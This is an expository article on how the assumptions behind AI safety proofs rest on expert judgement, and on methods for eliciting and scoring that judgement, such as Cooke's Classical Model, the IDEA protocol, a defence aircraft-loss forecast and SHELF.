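# Eliciting and Checking the Human Knowledge Behind AI Safety Guarantees

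## What safety guarantees take from people

In artificial intelligence (AI), a safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system will avoid a defined kind of failure, such as a robot falling down the stairs while it learns to walk. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the world, which people build partly from measurements and partly from their judgement about things nobody has measured, such as how slippery a floor can get or which situations resemble one another. Structured expert elicitation means collecting such judgements by a fixed and documented procedure. Its typical uses are outside AI, such as estimating volcanic hazard or the burden of food-borne disease.

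Most of these proofs give a conditional guarantee: if a list of assumptions A holds, the chance of an unsafe act is at most δ (delta), a small number such as 0.01. Any assumption in A that people supply from judgement instead of measurement is a human input. If an assumption is false of the real system, which is called misspecification, the proof is still mathematically valid, but its guarantee no longer applies to the system.

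The strength of a guarantee depends on the period δ covers. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) proves that, with probability at least 1−δ, its learning algorithm never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. A guarantee that applies δ to each step separately is much weaker. If each step independently has a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred steps is about 63%.

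### Four kinds of input

Four kinds of knowledge could keep a non-swimmer safe when wading into an unfamiliar lake, and each has a counterpart in the proofs.

- A **prior** is a probability distribution that states what someone believes before seeing the data at hand. The wader may think that nine in ten lakes of this sort have a broad, shallow shelf.
- An **initial safe set** contains the states, actions or settings that people declare safe before learning starts. For the wader it is the ankle-deep strip along the beach.
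- A **similarity relation** is a rule saying which situations are alike enough for knowledge of one to apply to the other. Having tested the bottom on one side of a jetty, the wader treats the other side as the same.
- A **bound on a rate of change** is an upper limit on how fast something can vary. Mathematicians call it a Lipschitz bound when it limits change per unit of distance. If the lakebed drops by no more than 10 cm per metre, a wader standing in 50 cm of water can walk five metres in any direction and still be in no more than a metre of water.

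Guarantees usually combine several of these. The algorithm of Roderick and colleagues starts from an initial safe set and a measure of similarity. They illustrate this with a tightrope walker who practises on a low wire because the same movements will work on a high one. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes more assumptions. Its method is for robots that must keep an expected safety cost under a limit while they learn. The assumptions include a first guess at how the robot moves, a function (the kernel) that fixes how much behaviour at one point reveals about behaviour at another, a cap on how wrong the first guess can be, and Lipschitz bounds on the guess and the kernel. The method also requires at least one way of acting that is safe under every model of the robot within the cap. The first guess can come from old data or a simulator, but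 someone must still quantify the gap between the simulator and the real robot.

### Why a learner cannot start from nothing

A system cannot always find out for itself which actions are safe without knowledge from people. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the "Heaven or Hell" problem as motivation. In this problem, a learner has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and neither can be undone. Nothing the learner can observe beforehand distinguishes them.

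If two worlds differ only in which of two actions is fatal, a learner with no prior knowledge must behave the same way in both. If it picks the first action with probability p, it comes to ruin with probability p in one world and 1−p in the other. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so no algorithm can guarantee a lower risk of ruin across both worlds. More data would not help, because the first informative observation arrives after the choice. Adding a third option, "stay put", helps only if the learner already knows that staying put is harmless, and that knowledge is an initial safe set with one member. Vignola and colleagues therefore call safe exploration without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed".

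Plaut and colleagues describe three ways around the problem. Most researchers assume that every error is recoverable, for instance because someone periodically resets the learner to its starting point. They can also make this assumption less obviously, by scoring the learner only against the best it could do from its current position. By that measure, a learner in Hell is a complete success, since every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. A smaller group gives the learner enough prior knowledge to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues take the third approach, which lets the learner ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations.

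Their learner begins with no knowledge of its environment, but it still needs human input, which it gets later from the mentor's answers. The proof also assumes that what is safe in one state is probably safe in a similar one (they call this local generalization). The guarantee is that the learner avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would, so a learner with a reckless mentor can be reckless too and still satisfy it.

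### When the assumption is in doubt

Suppose, then, that people have supplied A and nobody is certain of it. Write q for the probability that A is false. The overall risk splits into two parts:

P(unsafe) = P(unsafe | A) · P(A) + P(unsafe | not A) · P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The proof caps the first conditional probability at δ, and P(A) is 1−q. About the case in which A is false the proof establishes nothing, so the only value for P(unsafe | not A) that needs no further argument is 1. This gives

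P(unsafe) ≤ δ(1−q) + q

With δ = 0.01 and q = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.008 + 0.2 = 0.208, so a guarantee stated as "99% safe" cannot rule out failure in one case out of five.

| δ (from the proof) | q (from judgement) | Ceiling on overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.208 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2008 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.109 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0298 |

A theorem that makes δ ten times smaller lowers the ceiling from 0.208 to 0.2008, and a perfect theorem lowers it only to 0.2. Halving q, the doubt about A, nearly halves the ceiling. When q is much larger than δ, more mathematical work on δ barely lowers the ceiling.

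*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applied the same identity to scientific reports on catastrophes, with A standing for "the argument is sound". In its example, the reported chance of disaster is one in a billion. If the chance of a flaw in the argument and the chance of disaster given a flaw are both one in a thousand, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

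Their example also points to a weakness of the ceiling. A false assumption does not always lead to harm, so 0.208 is a worst case rather than a forecast. If harm followed a false assumption only one time in ten, the same δ and q would give 0.028. But that one-in-ten figure is also a judgement, and it is harder to make than q because it concerns a world in which the model has already failed.

A value of 0.2 for q may not be too pessimistic, because A is usually a list of assumptions, and the chance that at least one is false can be as large as the sum of their separate chances. Five assumptions, each with a 4% chance of being false, can bring q to 0.2. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found this effect in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. To reach 95% confidence in a fragment whose seven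 components all had to hold, they needed 99.3% confidence in each. An argument with independent lines of support would give more confidence, and Ord and colleagues likewise recommend a second, independent argument to reduce the doubt.

In the formula, δ comes from a proof and is normally a chance over random noise and the data the system happens to meet, while q comes from judgement and is a degree of belief about a fact. The lakebed either drops faster than 10 cm per metre or it doesn't, and repeating the walk will not make it do so one time in five. Putting both numbers into one sum assumes that a degree of belief is interchangeable with a frequency, which Bayesians accept and some statisticians do not. It also assumes that the proof's δ applies in every world where A is true, and that the person who judged q had exactly the theorem's A in mind. The sum describes the risk before the run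 begins. Once data have come in, the chance of failure given those data can be higher than δ.

Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecaster to separate the two numbers. The forecaster predicts a sunny day, while the finding that such forecasts are wrong one time in twenty describes the forecasting process. The forecaster can count errors over years of past forecasts. Someone judging an assumption about a new AI system often has no such record, so any support for q has to come from how well that person judges other things. Some statisticians decline to name a single prior and instead compute the worst case over every prior that fits the few beliefs an expert will commit to.

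### Getting numbers from experts

Elicitors normally ask people for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of a quantity, which are the values they believe it falls below with those probabilities. An angler who knows the lake might give 4, 7 and 10 cm per metre for the steepest drop. Anyone who then uses 10 as the Lipschitz bound accepts q = 0.05, since the angler leaves a 5% chance that the true figure is higher. With δ = 0.01, the ceiling on the risk becomes 0.0595.

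That step is valid only if the angler is calibrated, meaning that events the angler gives a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time. Over many questions, a calibrated person's 90% intervals contain the true value nine times in ten. People are commonly overconfident and give intervals that are too narrow. If true values exceed the angler's 95% quantiles one time in five, q is nearer 0.2 than 0.05, and the ceiling returns to 0.208 with no change to the theorem.

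Overconfidence on that scale is common. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 93 experts gave 75% intervals for four outcomes. Well-calibrated intervals would have contained three of the four outcomes on average, but the experts' contained 1.8, and those of 1,459 laypeople contained 0.5. Four outcomes of one pandemic are weak evidence about any single person, because one surprise can affect all four. But the pattern recurs across subjects. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, looked at 33 applications of one elicitation method and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

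They could tell because the method includes seed questions. These are questions from the expert's own field whose answers the expert does not know but the analyst knows or will learn. For example, the analyst could ask the angler for the depth at spots where the analyst has already lowered a weighted line. The expert's answers are used to calculate a calibration score, which can determine how much weight each expert gets in aggregation, the step that combines several experts' judgements into one distribution. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) warns that when the answers to seed questions share a cause, one common anomaly can give a perfectly calibrated expert a very low score.

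Combining experts' judgments can compensate for much of their individual inaccuracy. Colson and Cooke report that weighting experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally. In *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, a study in three African countries, no individual expert was statistically accurate, despite prior training, but the weighted combination was accurate in all three countries. The analysts had optimised those combinations on the same seed questions used to test them, so this is weaker evidence about new questions than it first appears.

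### Gathering, calibrating and auditing an input

Gathering an input means obtaining the number. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts individually estimate each quantity and write down their reasons, discuss where they disagree, and then estimate again. A procedure like this catches misread questions and forgotten considerations, but it cannot show that the final figure is right, since a group can agree on a wrong one.

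Calibration checks experts' judgments against known answers, on questions other than the one of interest. It is better at exposing bad judges than at certifying good ones. In *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022) examined one expert whose 90% intervals had caught only 5 of 13 true values, which any test would flag. But their stricter test also failed to certify an expert whose 80% intervals had caught 10 of 13, as close to 80% as thirteen questions allow. They say such a test needs more than 50 questions to be useful, while real elicitations tend to have between 10 and 30. Good calibration on one kind of question also may not carry over to another. Economists at Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that professional forecasters' stated uncertainty was in line with their errors up to a year ahead but not beyond. The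 inputs to a safety proof often concern conditions further from experience than the economy a year ahead.

In an audit, someone who did not supply the number checks the number itself, as it is used in the proof. For the lake, the auditor would first ask what question the angler answered. The angler may have been thinking of the bathing beach, while the theorem concerns the steepest drop anywhere the wader might go. In that case, even a perfectly calibrated answer would be to the wrong question. Written reasons make such mismatches visible. The auditor can then take a boat out and measure. A single drop of 15 cm within a metre would refute the bound of 10 cm, but a thousand gentler readings would not prove it, because the lake bed could be steeper between them.

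## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The 33 applications that Colson and Cooke reviewed used the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed with colleagues at Delft in the late 1980s. European and US nuclear regulators used it in the 1990s. Later users include the World Health Organization, for food-borne disease, and scientists advising on the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. The model is named after classical statistics because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests it against known answers.

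Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the seed questions and for the target questions, the ones somebody needs answered. Ten seed questions are usual, but *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) recommends at least 15 where time allows. The analyst calculates two scores for each expert from the answers and uses their product as the expert's weight.

### Statistical accuracy

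The first score is the calibration score, which Cooke now calls statistical accuracy because engineers took "calibration" to mean adjusting the experts.

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four ranges. If the quantiles are right, 5% of true answers should fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% in the highest. For ten seed questions, the expected counts are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5.

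Suppose the actual counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so that six answers out of ten fall outside the expert's 90% intervals. The analyst measures how far the observed shares s are from the expected shares p with the relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

I(s, p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

In this example, this quantity is 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45), or about 0.75. It would be zero if the shares matched exactly. Multiplying 0.75 by twice the number of seed questions gives a test statistic of about 15.0. If the expert's quantiles were right and the answers were independent of one another, this statistic would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, and a value of 15.0 or more would occur about 0.2% of the time. That p-value, 0.002, is the expert's statistical accuracy.

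A high score is therefore good, but small differences between high scores mean little. With ten seed questions, the best possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets when the four ranges contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers. Hanea and Nane compare an expert who reached this score with one who gave the same 90% intervals but whose medians equalled the true answer on four questions. An answer equal to the median is counted in the range below it, so the second expert's counts were 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score was only 0.39. They advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and not ranking experts within that group. The chi-square approximation is also rough with ten questions, because each outer range is expected to hold only half an answer. Cooke accepts in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (2022) that ten questions are enough to identify only large differences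 between experts.

Comparing frequencies over the whole set of answers exposes errors that scoring each answer separately and adding up the results can miss. Cooke rejects separate scoring with the example of someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 tosses. Each toss gets the same score whether it lands heads or tails, so the total is the same for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails.

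### Information

Experts can be accurate and still be of little use if their intervals are very wide. The second score, information, measures how concentrated each expert's distribution is compared with a shared background distribution.

For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, if known, and extends it by 10% at each end. The background distribution is usually uniform over this extended interval. An expert's quantiles divide the interval into four ranges, which hold 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the expert's probability, spread evenly within each range. The expert's information score for the question is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), where pₖ is the expert's probability for the k-th range and rₖ is the share of the interval that the range covers. The analyst averages this score over the seed questions.

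On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 have an information score of 0.55. Halving the interval, with quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, roughly doubles the score. The score also depends on how the probability is spread within the interval. Hanea and Nane show that quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score about as high as 40, 50 and 60, although the interval is three times as wide, because almost half the probability lies between 15 and 17.

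### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information, or zero if accuracy is below a cut-off. Within a panel, information rarely differs by more than a factor of three, while accuracy differs by orders of magnitude, so the weights depend mostly on accuracy. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that in the 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times that of the worst expert in the same panel.

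The cut-off makes the product of the two scores a strictly proper scoring rule in the long run. Under such a rule, experts maximise their expected score only by stating what they really believe. Cooke wanted this property so that experts could not gain weight by shading their answers. However, ten questions are a short run, and critics have objected that the accuracy score by itself is not a proper scoring rule.

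To see how the weights affect a safety guarantee, suppose three anglers answer ten seed questions about the lake and then estimate its steepest drop. The cut-off is 0.05.

| Angler | Seed answers in the four ranges | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight | Steepest drop in cm per metre (5%, 50%, 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 | 4, 7, 10 |
| B | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 4, 8, 16 |
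| C | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 5, 8, 13 |

The analyst then takes the weighted average of the anglers' probability distributions, which is called a linear pool. If the theorem assumes a maximum drop of 10 cm per metre, the probability q that this assumption is false is 0.05 under angler A's distribution, 0.36 under the weighted pool and 0.25 under a pool with equal weights. With δ = 0.01, relying on the weighted pool instead of angler A raises the ceiling on overall risk from about 0.06 to about 0.37. To reduce the weighted pool's q to 0.05, the theorem would have to assume a maximum drop of about 15.6 cm per metre. A wader standing in 50 cm of water could then walk only 3.2 metres, instead of 5, before the water might be more than a metre deep.

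Theory does not fix the cut-off. Analysts often try each expert's accuracy in turn as the cut-off, score the resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cut-off that gives the pool the highest score. This usually gives weight to only one or two experts. The others still affect the result, because their quantiles help set the background range. Hanea and Nane describe a study of ice sheets in which removing one zero-weight expert entirely would have lowered the pool's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3.

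The weights are also relative, so the best expert on a poor panel can receive nearly all the weight. Calleo re-examined a panel on political violence in which all 15 experts had accuracy scores below 0.001. The optimised weights gave one expert 98% of the total. Anyone auditing a number from the Classical Model therefore needs to see the scores as well as the weights.

### Averaging quantiles

Averaging the experts' quantiles is simpler than averaging their distributions, and many analysts do it, some without realising that the two differ. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging quantiles a "rather severe mistake". In their example, two experts give 90% intervals of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives an interval of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's and contains no value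 that either thought likely. Averaging the distributions gives an interval from just above 0 to just below 11.

Averaging the experts' quantiles gives an interval exactly as wide as their intervals are on average, however much they disagree about where it should be. The method therefore ignores their disagreement, which is evidence of uncertainty. For the three anglers, the average of the 95% quantiles is 13 cm per metre. The equal-weight pool gives a 10% chance that the true figure is higher, so using 13 as a 95% bound would make q 10% instead of the intended 5%.

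Colson and Cooke report that distributions made by averaging quantiles scored below 0.05 for accuracy in 18 of the 33 studies, and below 0.001 in nine. Only one equal-weight pool in their results table scored below 0.05. Some researchers have nevertheless recommended averaging quantiles, and the method is common in published work.

Averaging experts' medians can be less accurate than pooling their distributions, even when the user wants only a single best estimate. In one US study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200. Across 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from the median of an equal-weight pool, and 1.65 times that from a performance-weighted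 pool.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Most individual experts failed these tests in the 33 studies, whose panels had 4 to 21 experts, each answering 7 to 17 seed questions. By 2020 the collection had grown to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and about three quarters of the experts scored below 0.05.

Pools score much better. Hanea and Nane looked at 222 pooled distributions from 74 studies. A third of the distributions used equal weights, and only 6.7% of the 222 scored below 0.05. But pooling does not always help. In a Spanish panel listed in Cooke's 2022 update, both the equal-weight and the performance-weighted pool scored below 0.0001.

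Equal weighting already removes much of the problem and needs no seed questions, so the dispute is about whether performance weights add enough to justify the work. Early comparisons strongly favoured performance weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives two reasons for caution. The comparisons measured success by accuracy times information, the same formula that sets the weights, and they tested the weights on the seed questions used to set them.

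The decision analyst Robert Clemen had raised the second problem in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and tested the pool on the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng applied the same procedure to larger sets and found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 studies but not in a set of 40.

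Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of heads and another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts have done equally well, so the pool weights them equally and gives heads a probability of 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pool now gives tails a probability of only 32%. The analyst then tests the pool on the missing tail. Repeating this for each of ten tosses reduces the pool's likelihood to about 1% of what it was with equal weights. The example shows that the bias exists, but two opposite experts who tie exactly are an extreme case, so it gives little indication of how large the bias is in a real panel.

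Colson and Cooke used larger test sets instead. They set the weights on 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split (45 for ten questions). Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. When the results were averaged over splits of all sizes, performance weights did better in 23 studies. In a study labelled San Diego, they did worse at every split size.

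Cooke and colleagues repeated the 80% test on the 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least that lopsided in favor of performance weights would be about two in ten million.

Those wins are for accuracy multiplied by information. On accuracy alone, performance weights averaged 0.43 on the test questions and equal weights averaged 0.54, where a perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5. Performance weights won because their distributions were narrower. Cooke and colleagues consider the large gain in information a good trade for the small loss of accuracy. The trade is less clearly good for a safety proof, which usually needs a bound that the true value rarely exceeds. A narrower distribution lets the system do more, but the guarantee depends on the tail being right. Test sets of two or three questions are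 too small to show which method has the better tails.

The result also supports the method in general more than any particular set of weights. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the analyst could hold out three questions in 560 ways. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of them, and for seven of the eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the three chosen.

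### Are the differences between experts chance?

Weighting experts by performance would be pointless if they differed only because some were tired or unlucky with the questions. To test whether this was so, Cooke and colleagues took the experts' answers to each seed question in a study and randomly assigned them to imaginary experts, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real people's answers. They made 1,000 such panels for every study and compared their scores with the real panel's.

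If the differences were due to chance, the real panel's average accuracy would be above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in about 2.5 of the 49 studies. It was above that percentile in 20. The lowest score in a panel was even harder to reproduce by shuffling, which suggests that some people are persistently bad at the task. Cooke got much the same result when he extended the test to 58 studies, with 615 experts and 693 seed questions. He estimated that chance might still explain the differences in a fifth to a quarter of panels.

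The shuffling test shows that experts differ in ability, but only tests on fresh questions can show whether those differences are measured well enough to use in weighting. Cooke and colleagues argue that the shuffling test is also evidence against equal weights, because shuffling would make no difference if equal weights were at least as good as performance weights. That does not follow, because the experts in a panel can differ in ability while ten questions measure the difference too noisily for performance weights to improve on equal weights.

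### Re-analyses since 2023

Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, compared the Classical Model with a method that needs no seed questions. It treats the experts' quantiles as data and uses them to update an outside decision maker's prior, with a statistical model that allows for experts who think alike. They applied both methods to 45 older Delft studies and scored each method by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true answer. Their method did better than both equal weights and the Classical Model, even though the Classical Model had the advantage of being tested on the questions that had set its weights. However, the log score adds up results question by question, and Cooke rejects that kind of scoring.

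In one of those studies, 11 experts on erosion in dams answered 11 seed questions. Every expert gave intervals that were too narrow. The best individual had an average log score of −2.78, the equal-weight pool −1.70 and the new method −0.68, where higher is better. Wilson and colleagues also object to the work that seed questions involve, and to the fact that the Classical Model can give all the weight to one expert.

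The accuracy score assumes that seed answers are independent, so Calleo's warning about answers that share a cause applies to it too. If the lake was unusually low on the day the analyst measured its depth, all ten answers are too shallow together, and they provide less information than ten independent answers would. In three studies whose seed questions covered the same quantities in several regions and periods, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 independent questions.

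Across 45 published studies with 453 experts, 75% of the experts had accuracy scores below 0.05. That figure would be 61% if dependence had reduced the effective number of questions by a third, and 53% if it had reduced the number by half. So some of the experts who failed may have been well calibrated, but most would still fail under a fairly strong correction.

Dependence between seed questions also weakens the evidence from splitting them. An angler who happened to guess shallow would do well on the questions that set the weights and on those that test them, because the same low water affected both. Calleo recommends keeping related questions on the same side of the split. Colson and Cooke used every possible split, which often puts related questions on both sides. Their count of 26 wins, and the later count of 42, may therefore overstate the advantage of performance weights.

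Calleo's simulations, where the true answers to new questions are known, give the method more support. Performance weights with no cut-off reduced prediction error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Optimising the cut-off put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and removed most or all of that gain. Correcting the scores for dependence made them more accurate as p-values but did not improve the predictions.

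### From seed questions to targets

All these tests measure whether experts' skill carries over from some seed questions to others. Analysts need it to carry over to the target questions, but they can rarely check that, because they turn to experts when nobody can observe the answer in time. Hanea and Nane call this carry-over to the targets one of the main assumptions of the Classical Model. Cooke and colleagues concede that their results might not extend to the targets if the differences between experts came from something specific to the seed questions.

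*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment in which experienced teachers scored better than students on technical questions in their field, but no better on general knowledge. This is a reason to take seed questions from the experts' own subject. The form of the question matters too. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities.

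Analysts try to keep the gap small by choosing seed questions that resemble the targets. The best are predictions in the same field whose outcomes will be known soon after the elicitation, such as figures in an official report due the following month. Unpublished past data from the same field and predictions in a neighbouring field are next best, and past data from a neighbouring field are a last resort. The more novel the target, the further down this list the analyst has to go. One panel had to judge the effect of a parasite on an oyster species in which it had not been studied, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.

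The bounds in safety proofs make this harder because they concern extremes. Questions about ten measured depths near the beach would test whether the anglers know typical depths, but the theorem depends on the steepest drop anywhere in the lake. The analyst could instead ask for the steepest drop in each of ten other lakes that surveyors have mapped. Those questions would have the same form as the target question, but they would test what the anglers know about other lakes.

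## Estimating, discussing and estimating again

In the Classical Model, experts estimate alone, so one of them could misread a question without anyone noticing. In other protocols, experts compare their answers and then revise them. One such protocol, IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), is popular in ecology.

Experts first investigate each question and privately write down an estimate, so that nobody defers to a senior or talkative colleague. A facilitator then shows the group all the answers and leads a discussion of why they differ. Afterwards each expert privately estimates again, with no need to agree with the others. The analyst averages the second estimates, usually with equal weights.

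In 2017 the Australian Department of Defence combined IDEA with the Classical Model's seed questions and performance weights to forecast losses of an aircraft it proposed to buy. In *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues report what each part of the procedure added.

### Forecasting aircraft losses

The department gave the aircraft a pseudonym, the Skua. Australian forces had never flown it, so the department's analysts modelled its losses from records of its use elsewhere. They needed experts to adjust the model for Australian conditions.

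They asked 17 questions of the same form. In one, a foreign air force and the Australian forces operate equally large fleets of Skuas over the same period, and the foreign force loses a certain number because its aircrew are inexperienced. All else being equal, how many would Australia lose for that reason? Other questions were about causes such as weather or communications systems.

The department invited 113 people. Twenty-three agreed to take part, and the 20 who finished ranged from new graduates to principal engineers. They had two and a half weeks to fill in a spreadsheet at their desks. Each then attended a two-day workshop, where the group discussed every question and gave second estimates. The spreadsheet also contained 15 seed questions, most of them about past events described on public websites or in published papers.

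The spreadsheet included links to the sources of the answers to the seed questions. The experts were supposed to ignore these links, but some took them for recommended reading. The analysts had to exclude 11 of the 20 experts from the scoring because they had seen or already knew at least one source. They also dropped a seed question that duplicated another. The results therefore come from nine experts, all men, and 14 questions. Excluding the other 11 made little difference to the equal-weight estimates for the Skua itself.

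### Lowest, highest, best guess, confidence

For each quantity, the experts answered four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for the extremes first guards against anchoring, the tendency to start from a number already in mind and adjust too little. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, demonstrated anchoring with about 180 people on his training courses. He asked them how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely that it had counted more than 2 million. People who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both. A best guess given first could pull the extremes towards it in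 the same way.

The fourth question is meant to reduce overconfidence. People find it hard to give a range that matches a probability set by someone else. When O'Hagan asked people for an upper limit on the length of a taxi ride, their first answers averaged about 90 minutes, whether he asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. In the four-step format, experts choose their own range and then say how confident they are in it.

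The analyst then has to convert every range to the same confidence level. If B is the best guess, U the highest value, C the stated confidence and S the standard level, the new upper limit is

B + (U − B) × S/C

and the lower limit follows in the same way. Suppose an angler gives 5 and 11 cm per metre as limits on the lake's steepest drop, with a best guess of 8 and 60% confidence. For a 90% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5, and gets 3.5 to 12.5.

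This rule assumes that confidence grows in proportion to the width of the range. If the angler's beliefs follow a normal distribution, the multiplier should be about 1.95 and the upper limit 13.9. Using 12.5 as the Lipschitz bound would then leave a 10% chance that the true figure is higher, instead of the intended 5%.

The evidence for the four-step question is modest. Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested it in three studies with 79 epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists. Intervals that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so 68% of the time, which was better than in earlier research. In the two studies that compared it with a format that fixed the confidence level in advance, the four-step question did better, but the results were compatible with anything from almost no advantage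 to a very large one.

The order of the questions seems to matter less. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) ran three online experiments with 550 members of the public, some of whom gave their best guess first and some last. Order had no significant effect on the accuracy of best guesses in eight of nine tests. It also had no significant effect on how often the 80% intervals contained the true value, which was only 62% to 67% of the time. All participants rated their own confidence, so the experiments provide no evidence against that step.

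### What averaging, discussion and weighting changed

In the Skua study, the largest improvement came from averaging the experts' first-round estimates, before anyone had met. The typical expert's 90% intervals in that round contained only 5 of the 14 true answers. Pooling all nine experts with equal weight gave intervals that contained 13, though they were about twice as wide. Only one expert scored above 0.05 on statistical accuracy, while the pool scored 0.53. Neither years of experience nor self-ratings predicted who would do well, although nine people are too few to settle that.

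Discussion improved the statistical accuracy of eight of the nine individuals, though six of the nine still scored below 0.05. Their 90% intervals typically contained two or three more true answers. The pool had little room to improve, since its intervals already contained 13 of the 14 true answers. Its accuracy score rose from 0.53 to 0.66, but only because its median for one question shifted from just one side of the true answer to the other.

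The case for performance weights was weaker. Before the discussion, the four weighted pools had narrower intervals than the equal-weight pool, and these still contained 13 of the 14 answers. Their combined scores for accuracy and information were 0.55 to 0.71, against 0.41 for equal weights. After the discussion, all four scores dropped, two of them below the score for equal weights. The analysts also tested the weights on the same 14 questions they had used to set them, which favours weighting. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, combined the same two methods in forecasts for the Great Barrier Reef and likewise concluded that weighting can help but that nobody can count on it in advance.

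After the discussion, the equal-weight pool's intervals became slightly wider on the seed questions but 29% narrower on the Skua questions, which were the ones the department needed answered. The defence team attributed this to the difference in format. Experts had answered the Skua questions in whole aircraft, often with modest confidence, and converting their ranges to 90% confidence had made the ranges much wider than the experts expected. The narrower intervals may be an improvement, but the seed questions can't be used to confirm this, because the experts' intervals on those did not change in the same way.

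A larger study of the reef gives better evidence that discussion helps. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and asked them about 14 events that had not yet happened, so nobody could look up the answers. The pooled estimates almost always beat individual estimates, and the second round improved both.

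### Agreeing on one distribution

The Sheffield elicitation framework, or SHELF, goes further than IDEA by having the group agree on a single distribution. Four to eight experts normally meet for a day or so. Beforehand, the organisers collect the relevant evidence in a dossier, which the experts read and add to. This counters availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, such as their own recent work.

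At the meeting, each expert privately writes down a plausible range, a median and two quartiles. The median and quartiles divide the possible values into four equally likely parts. O'Hagan prefers quartiles to the 5% and 95% quantiles used in the Classical Model because people judge small probabilities badly. The facilitator then reveals the answers and asks the experts to explain their differences by pointing to evidence in the dossier.

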